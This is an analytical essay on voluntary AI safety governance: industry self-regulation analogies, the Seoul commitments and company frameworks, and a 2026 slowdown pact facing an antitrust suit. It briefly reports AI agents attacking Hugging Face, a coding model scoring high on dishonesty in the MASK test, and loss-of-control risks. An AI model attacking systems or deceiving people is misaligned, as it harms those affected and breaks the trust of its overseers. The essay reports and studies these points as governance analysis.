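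The codes specified what companies had to do but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste, but a company chose its own targets and could comply by using less office paper. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

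King and Lenox compared members with non-members to find out whether membership affected how much companies polluted. Lenox told a student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the sample included 1,500 chemical companies and that the researchers had allowed for plant size and product type. Members had reduced their pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

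The comparison has a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies with difficult pollution problems might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Cleaner companies might equally have joined because they were going to improve anyway. King and Lenox ran a second analysis to address this and found no statistically significant effect, but that analysis depended on the few plants whose membership status changed.

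Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey could push Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but that pressure wouldn't directly change pollution in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

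On average, members' plants didn't reduce their pollution relative to output, measured roughly by number of employees, any more than similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. That would cancel about a year of the industry's normal improvement, which averaged 6 percent annually. A small group of plants improved because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse.

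King and Lenox's explanation of how such a programme can backfire also applies to AI. Membership can act as a smokescreen, because a careless company gets the same credential as a careful one and can cite it after an accident. Membership is probably less useful to the Forum's companies in this way, since there are only six and the public already knows most of them by name. But outsiders could measure chemical pollution using figures that plants had to report to the government, while there is no comparable public record of how carefully each AI developer tests its models or protects them from theft.

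### Inspectors with insurance behind them

The American nuclear industry gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the inspection body it set up after Three Mile Island, much more power than the Frontier Model Forum has. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and experienced plant operators inspect one another's sites. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed among the reasons it works numerical grades, industry pressure, insurance rates, and independence from both its members and the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the commission's chair as calling INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the commission's own.

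Insurance helps explain why utilities accept this. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney notes that, under American liability law, the owners of nuclear plants in effect insure one another, so an accident at one plant costs them all money. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety and to support inspectors who will report a bad plant. Devanney adds that it would be almost impossible to get insurance for a plant outside INPO. A utility that refused to join could go out of business, even though membership is legally voluntary.

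INPO can also use the threat of government action against its members. King and Lenox report that it had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Such disclosures were exceptional. In 1991 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the regulator could see INPO's evaluations but didn't routinely base its actions on them. INPO could therefore keep most of its findings confidential and still threaten a stubborn member with regulatory action.

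INPO's effect is harder to measure because all the utilities joined, leaving no similar American plants outside the programme for comparison. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many of INPO's precautions may therefore have paid for themselves, so its record is weaker evidence about precautions that cost a company money without saving any.

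Newer nuclear companies are also less willing to take part in INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme to build advanced reactors quickly was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. An industry consultant said that newcomers haven't seen the savings and tend to regard INPO as more red tape. Most of them have never built a reactor, so they currently have less to lose from an accident at another company's plant.

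AI developers have no arrangement that makes them pay for each other's disasters. An insurance pool could create one, and it would give the Forum's members a reason to inspect each other, which they now lack. But insurers would have to set prices for accidents that have never happened, and the worst of those could cost more than the whole industry could pay.

### Whether trust has to come first

The Forum defends its narrow approach by arguing that companies won't share sensitive information if doing so gets them into trouble. In its May 2026 brief, it warned that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. Meserole told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Developers also need shared tests and definitions before anyone can enforce a common standard.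 If two developers measure biological risk differently, an inspector can't tell which of them has broken a joint rule.

This is a good argument for keeping penalties out of the channel for warnings, because a developer that is fined after reporting its own jailbreak will probably stop reporting jailbreaks. It is a weaker argument against penalties elsewhere. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential but still grades its members and puts pressure on the worst ones. The Forum suggests keeping voluntary sharing separate from formal reports to a government after an incident, so that one doesn't discourage the other. It could keep inspections separate from voluntary sharing too.

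The critics' case has become stronger with time. In 2023 Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules. The Forum's later work has been more useful than that suggests, since shared warnings and a virology test have practical value without enforcement. But after three years the Forum hasn't published a binding rule on when a member must delay a model, and Responsible Care shows that an industry body can hold meetings and share methods for more than a decade without making its members measurably cleaner.

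The effect of trust depends on which game the developers are playing. In an assurance game, years of regular contact between safety teams could make a joint pause possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, and the Forum would need either its own penalty, which its members would have to approve, or one imposed by an outside body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

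## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and what signatories did

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and another four joined in February 2025. They were a more varied group than the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are all American. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme case, not to build or release a model whose risks it couldn't control. Twelve of the twenty published a framework. The other eight faced no penalty, and several of the twelve later weakened their frameworks.

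### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. A signatory must assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, and assign people and money to the work.

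Paragraph IV could cost a developer the most. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company must not develop or deploy the model. Unlike OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own frameworks, paragraph IV makes no allowance for careless rivals.

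However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments let it define them by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards or how people will use the model. A company can therefore define its thresholds relative to its rivals' models, as Meta does, and paragraph IV might then never apply to a model that adds nothing to what those rivals already offer.

Signatories also promised to be open about how they were implementing the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company may change its approach, but it must publicly announce the change and explain why. The only firm deadline was for the frameworks,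 which were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

### Who signed and what the text left out

The first sixteen signatories included the best-known American developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Samsung, which sell AI alongside many other products, also signed. The rest were Inflection AI in the United States, Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea, Zhipu in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit.

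DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed, but the commitments still had broader participation than the Forum because xAI and three Chinese companies accepted them.

The text sets no common threshold and doesn't define "severe". One company could stop at a model that gives an amateur some help with a biological weapon, another could stop only at a model that does most of the work of making one, and both would comply. Because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy the paragraph on outside involvement by stating that there was none. The text also provides for no inspector, no penalty for breaking the promise, and no procedure for removing a company from the list.

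The definition of frontier AI is another weakness. It covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly behind the leaders can argue that the commitments don't apply to its models, even if those models are more dangerous than anything that existed when the developer signed.

An earlier agreement had already given some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to provide this access. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the new promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

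### How many published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, gives the following picture for December 2025.

| What the signatory did | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Signed at Seoul and published later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 7 |
| Joined in February 2025 and has a framework | Magic, Nvidia | 2 |
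| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

IBM summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Thirteen of the original sixteen companies had no framework when they signed, and seven of those thirteen later published one.

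The total had probably changed little by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected up to June, still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to give the regulator a framework, so it may have written one privately, but that would not fulfill its Seoul promise to publish one.

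Companies that had already published frameworks kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, eight of them from after Seoul. A count of publishers therefore does not distinguish a company that strengthens its framework from one that removes its main promise.

Location seems to have mattered. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories did.

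### What the frameworks contain

METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six did all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published the central parts of what they promised at Seoul, and two months later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

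*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the same twelve companies in much more detail. It used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, sorted into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0 on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, 25 percent if it partly addressed it, and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

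The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 safety indicators. The section on safety frameworks used SaferAI's criteria, but the experts chose their own weights and assigned the grades. The table gives both sets of results for the signatories.

| Signatory | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only |
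|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

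The median score in the SaferAI study was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and point out that the older industries had decades to develop their methods, so a better comparison is with what AI companies have already agreed to do. A framework that copied the best existing provision on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company had already accepted each of those provisions, so it is hard to argue that they are all impractical.

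Some of the low scores bear on the Seoul commitments themselves, which say that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues looked for a definition, in words or figures, of the most risk a company would accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining this in terms that outsiders could verify. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on explaining who decides whether to release a model, but outsiders still cannot tell what level of danger would oblige those people to refuse.

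Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, was the weakest area among the safeguards, with a median score of 6 percent. The frameworks mostly described research that the companies hoped to do. Part of the low score reflects the fact that nobody yet knows how to solve this problem. That doesn't explain the gaps in governance, where companies could copy many established practices from banks and nuclear operators. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven companies didn't mention internal audits.

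The scores depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because it also counted research and other safety work. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. Because the study grades documents, a careful company that publishes little could score worse than a careless one that promises a lot. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers, possibly because companies without dangerous models can make strict promises more easily.

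The Future of Life Institute results also suggest that signing is a poor guide to a company's safety practices. Among the four graded companies without a framework, the two that had signed at Seoul, Z.ai (D−) and Mistral (F), received the same grades as the two that hadn't, Alibaba (D−) and DeepSeek (F).

### Changes without reasons

Signatories had promised to explain any change of approach, and not all of them did. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but it dropped this promise from the August version and elsewhere replaced "would" with "may". Google DeepMind had defined one danger as AI that greatly accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell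 when a model meets the definition. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

Anthropic made a bigger change when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, one of the most demanding promises any signatory had made, but it published its reasons at length. On a literal reading, Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changing its approach, because the procedure requires an explanation and even a poor one would satisfy it.

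The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a signatory broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public free of charge, as an "experimental" release. It was arguably the most capable model in the world, and Google published nothing about its safety tests. A campaign group's chronology, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, sets out what happened next. On 3 April a Google product head told TechCrunch that there was no model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits,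 because the release was experimental. When Fortune (2025) asked about testing a few days later, Google replied that it had tested the model before release, but it didn't answer direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had been involved. (The institute had changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" that year.)

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. The card didn't mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April without naming any, and published a longer report in June.

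In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. Five months after releasing Gemini 2.5, the company also answered the question about government testing, saying that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers checked its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

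PauseAI thinks Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks, and explicitly violated paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders. The first charge is weak if Google tested the model before release, as it says it did, because paragraph I requires an assessment but doesn't set a deadline for publishing it. The second charge is stronger because Google had promised to explain how governments took part in its assessments, and it avoided the question when a reporter asked. But paragraph VIII has no deadline either, and Google could argue that a general explanation is enough, without one for every model. Google clearly fell short of what the public could reasonably have expected, but it is much less certain that it broke the terms of the commitments, mainly because they are so loosely worded.

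The lawmakers seem to have recognized this. In their letter, they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the agencies and companies that test each model, with dates. The Seoul text contains none of these rules.

Other signatories also published less than critics expected. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". The Seoul definition of frontier AI partly supports OpenAI's reasoning, since the company had other, more capable models.

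### xAI's late framework

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it missed this date, citing the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. In July xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, as Fortune (2025) reported. The finished framework followed in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

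The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Nobody outside xAI can show that the company removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but the sequence gives other developers good grounds to doubt that xAI would stop at a threshold it had set for itself.

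The final version included one clear rule, which barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher responds that losing control may be a greater danger with such models because they act on their own more often. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

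Among the disputes over signatories' conduct, this comes closest to a clear breach, because xAI's rule set a numerical threshold and the model did not meet it. But xAI also decided what the rule covered. OpenAI similarly interpreted its own framework in February 2026, when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking and released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought the framework required. OpenAI called the relevant wording ambiguous, and no independent body could settle the question before the release.

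### Models held back

Withholding a model because it has crossed a threshold would cost a developer more than any other step. OpenAI came close to doing this in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on Astra over the model's hacking ability before clearing it for release. This is roughly the process that paragraph IV describes. The episode shows that a threshold can affect what a company does, although the delay was short and OpenAI judged its own safeguards.

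Anthropic gave up more in the spring of 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But Anthropic's policy set out no safeguards for hacking, so the company seems to have acted on its own judgement and not because a published threshold required it to.

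When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. The government used its legal powers to take the model off the market rather than relying on the company's promise. No signatory has announced that it permanently abandoned a model because it couldn't bring the risk below its threshold.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul commitments cover risks across a model's whole life, but they require assessment before and during training only "as appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of freedom with unreleased models.

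### What companies would have done without Seoul

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't be the reason those exist. Magic also seems to have published one before it joined. The commitments might have led to the other eight frameworks, which came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks in September 2024, and METR counted twelve in March 2025. Eight companies had therefore published within about six months, around the deadline they had agreed with governments. METR's total was still twelve in December. If customer demand or general concern about AI had been the main cause, some of the remaining companies would probably have published during those nine months.

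The best alternative explanation is that companies expected legal requirements. The European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, and California's law on frontier AI followed in January 2026. Large companies could foresee at least the European rules. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have needed a similar document within a year or so anyway, so the Seoul commitments mostly led them to publish earlier. xAI (2025) states in its December framework that the document complies with the California law. But lawmakers based their requirements on documents that companies were already publishing, so the laws might have been different without the Seoul commitments.

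Customers may have influenced what some companies wrote. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, all of which worry corporate buyers. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. It would plausibly have given its customers a similar document without the summit.

The frameworks most likely to exist because of the Seoul commitments are therefore those of Naver and G42, which are based outside Europe and the United States and had less reason to prepare for those laws. Neither company is a leading developer. For the leading developers, the commitments probably affected when they published and what they called the document more than how much they were willing to give up.

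### The summits after Seoul

Governments had intended to build on the commitments. When the Seoul summit ended, the UK government announced that countries aimed to develop proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the French summit, as part of a wider push for global standards on particular AI risks. Common thresholds would have filled the biggest gap in the text, but companies still set their own. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one update since publication, the addition of new signatories in February 2025.

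The summits in France in 2025 and India in 2026 don't appear to have replaced the commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still judging companies by the Seoul text. It also tracked several other voluntary promises, but none was a successor agreed at either summit.

The closest thing to a follow-up was a reporting scheme that the G7 launched in February 2025. Developers answer a common questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had taken part. Meta, xAI and Mistral hadn't, although all three are based in G7 countries.

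The lack of a second deadline probably did more damage than the lack of a new text. A company that missed the February 2025 deadline had no later date to meet. An annual review of the signatories would have given governments and rivals a regular occasion to reward companies that showed restraint and punish those that didn't.

### A shared baseline or a signal without cost

The best argument for the Seoul commitments is that they gave companies in several countries the same basic task. Before the summit, a developer without a framework could say that such documents were one company's experiment. Afterwards, twelve companies described their safeguards in roughly comparable terms, so outsiders could grade them on the same criteria and notice when one of them removed a promise. The lawmakers who wrote to Google could point to a specific paragraph the company had signed. In an assurance game,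 players first need to know what everyone has agreed to. In paragraph IV, signatories also accepted, at least on paper, that some models should never be built, whatever competitors are doing.

However, companies gave up nothing by signing, so signing couldn't credibly signal their intentions. xAI and Mistral signed the same text as Anthropic, as did five other companies that have never published a framework. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. It warned that companies could improve their reputations by making safety promises without keeping them. Two months after the summit, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher). Anthropic and xAI have since removed some of their strictest rules.

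Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things. Seoul made companies' intentions easier to compare, which helped critics and lawmakers. It did much less for a developer deciding whether it could slow down without losing too much ground to rivals, because a published framework is poor evidence of what those rivals are doing. It also didn't increase the penalty for carelessness. The governments could easily have added a small penalty by taking companies that missed the deadline off the list. A signature would then at least have shown that a company had published its framework.

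## The 2026 agreement to slow down and the antitrust obstacle

The Seoul commitments left each company to set its own limits, and the signatories didn't promise to slow down together. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) came closer to such a promise in September 2026, when they publicly agreed within a single day that AI development should slow down, though not by how much. Six days later, four customers sued the companies over the agreement itself.

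### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They also wrote that nobody had the tools to do this, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

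The signatories didn't ask their employers to slow down, so signing committed the companies to nothing. Still, some were very senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where each developer needs to know that its rivals would also prefer to slow down, and that those rivals know it has the same preference. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

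### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a plan in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. That attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

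Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available at the time. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His case for pacing depended on this belief, since a slowdown that produced no progress on safety would only postpone the danger.

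The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access, a permanent place in the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. Amodei warned that some useful forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support. For the third, he suggested starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to negotiate. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but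 left each side with a deterrent.

### What the other companies accepted

Parekh (2026) reported in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was also in favour. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier.

Altman gave the most specific answer. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed federal safety standards, and OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. But he left open how much OpenAI would slow down. Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction, and neither is known to have proposed terms of his own.

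Nobody announced a measurable limit that all the companies had accepted, such as a cap on the computing power used in training or a minimum interval between models. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A developer that releases six models in a year can say it would otherwise have released eight. A limit on the rate of progress would also be hard to define. Anthropic had already struggled to apply its own threshold for faster AI progress, even with full access to its data.

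The companies had been cooperating privately before the essay appeared. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays Bloomberg's account of the briefing. Lehane argued that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an antitrust exemption, and pointed out that aviation competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

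The comparison with aviation supports sharing safety lessons better than it supports agreeing to slow down. Airlines can share what they learn from accidents and still compete for passengers. If they agreed to fly fewer planes, they would probably face an antitrust suit, even if fewer flights meant fewer crashes.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to do less

Customers benefit from competition because a seller that offers too little will lose them to a rival. If all the sellers agree to offer less, customers have no better seller to switch to. Oil companies that agree to cut production, for example, can raise the price of oil without discussing prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, therefore prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

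AI developers compete largely by improving their models. Suppose four companies each sell a subscription for $20 a month and release a better model every three months. If they agree to release one every six months instead, subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them, which an economist could describe as a price increase.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They treat the most blatant kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust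 violation.

A court might still apply the rule of reason to a pause, because judges usually reserve automatic condemnation for familiar arrangements with no plausible benefit. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies would respond with its benefits, and the plaintiffs could argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them too. If that argument failed, the court would weigh the harm against the benefits.

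The companies' main difficulty is that lower risk may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because the defence assumed that competition itself was unreasonable, and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. A developer that defends a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous makes a very similar argument.

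Companies can argue that some safety work is good for competition. If a shared test helps customers recognise a safe model, developers can compete on safety, and the market may grow as people come to trust the product. But the strongest reason for a slowdown is to protect people who never buy a model. The collective-action problem is worst for this kind of safety work, and antitrust law accommodates it least because a court may refuse to weigh the benefit to those people.

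Narrow agreements are much easier to defend. If companies agree to hold back any model that fails a specified test until they fix the fault, they can link the delay to a particular danger. An agreement to advance at half speed for a year has no such link, and plaintiffs could argue that joint testing would have been enough.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* sued in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They are four AI users from Florida and California who hope to represent everyone who pays for the defendants' services, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want a jury trial, an order to end the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times the loss that customers can prove).

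Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case based almost entirely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they say Lehane confirmed the deal when he disclosed the talks. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs believe the coordination began months before September.

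Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite these statements to argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

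The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to prove that the companies agreed on anything specific. Four executives said that the industry should slow down, but they set no rate, date or method of enforcement. Part of Amodei's essay was an appeal to governments, and American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask for a new law. Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they must show what it cost them, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been.

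This vagueness helps the companies in court but makes their agreement less useful for safety. An effective agreement would need specific terms, monitoring and penalties. Price-fixing cartels need the same features to survive, so a more effective private slowdown would be easier to prosecute.

The case was still at an early stage on 3 October, when Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court hadn't certified a class, so other subscribers had nothing to claim.

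### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for certain conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging," a business term for protecting a company's market position by keeping competitors out.

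Critics outside the government were also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) likewise thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

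Amodei gave these critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a strength in the theory of cooperation, but an antitrust lawyer would see an agreement that preserves everyone's position as a warning sign.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on who has to obey it. Suppose a newcomer is 12 months behind and the leaders halve their speed. If the newcomer continues at full speed, it will catch up in two years. But if the same limit applies to the newcomer, it will need 24 months to cover the distance that used to take 12, so the leaders will double their lead in time. Compliance costs could widen the gap further, since a team of inspectors is a much bigger burden for a small company than for Google.

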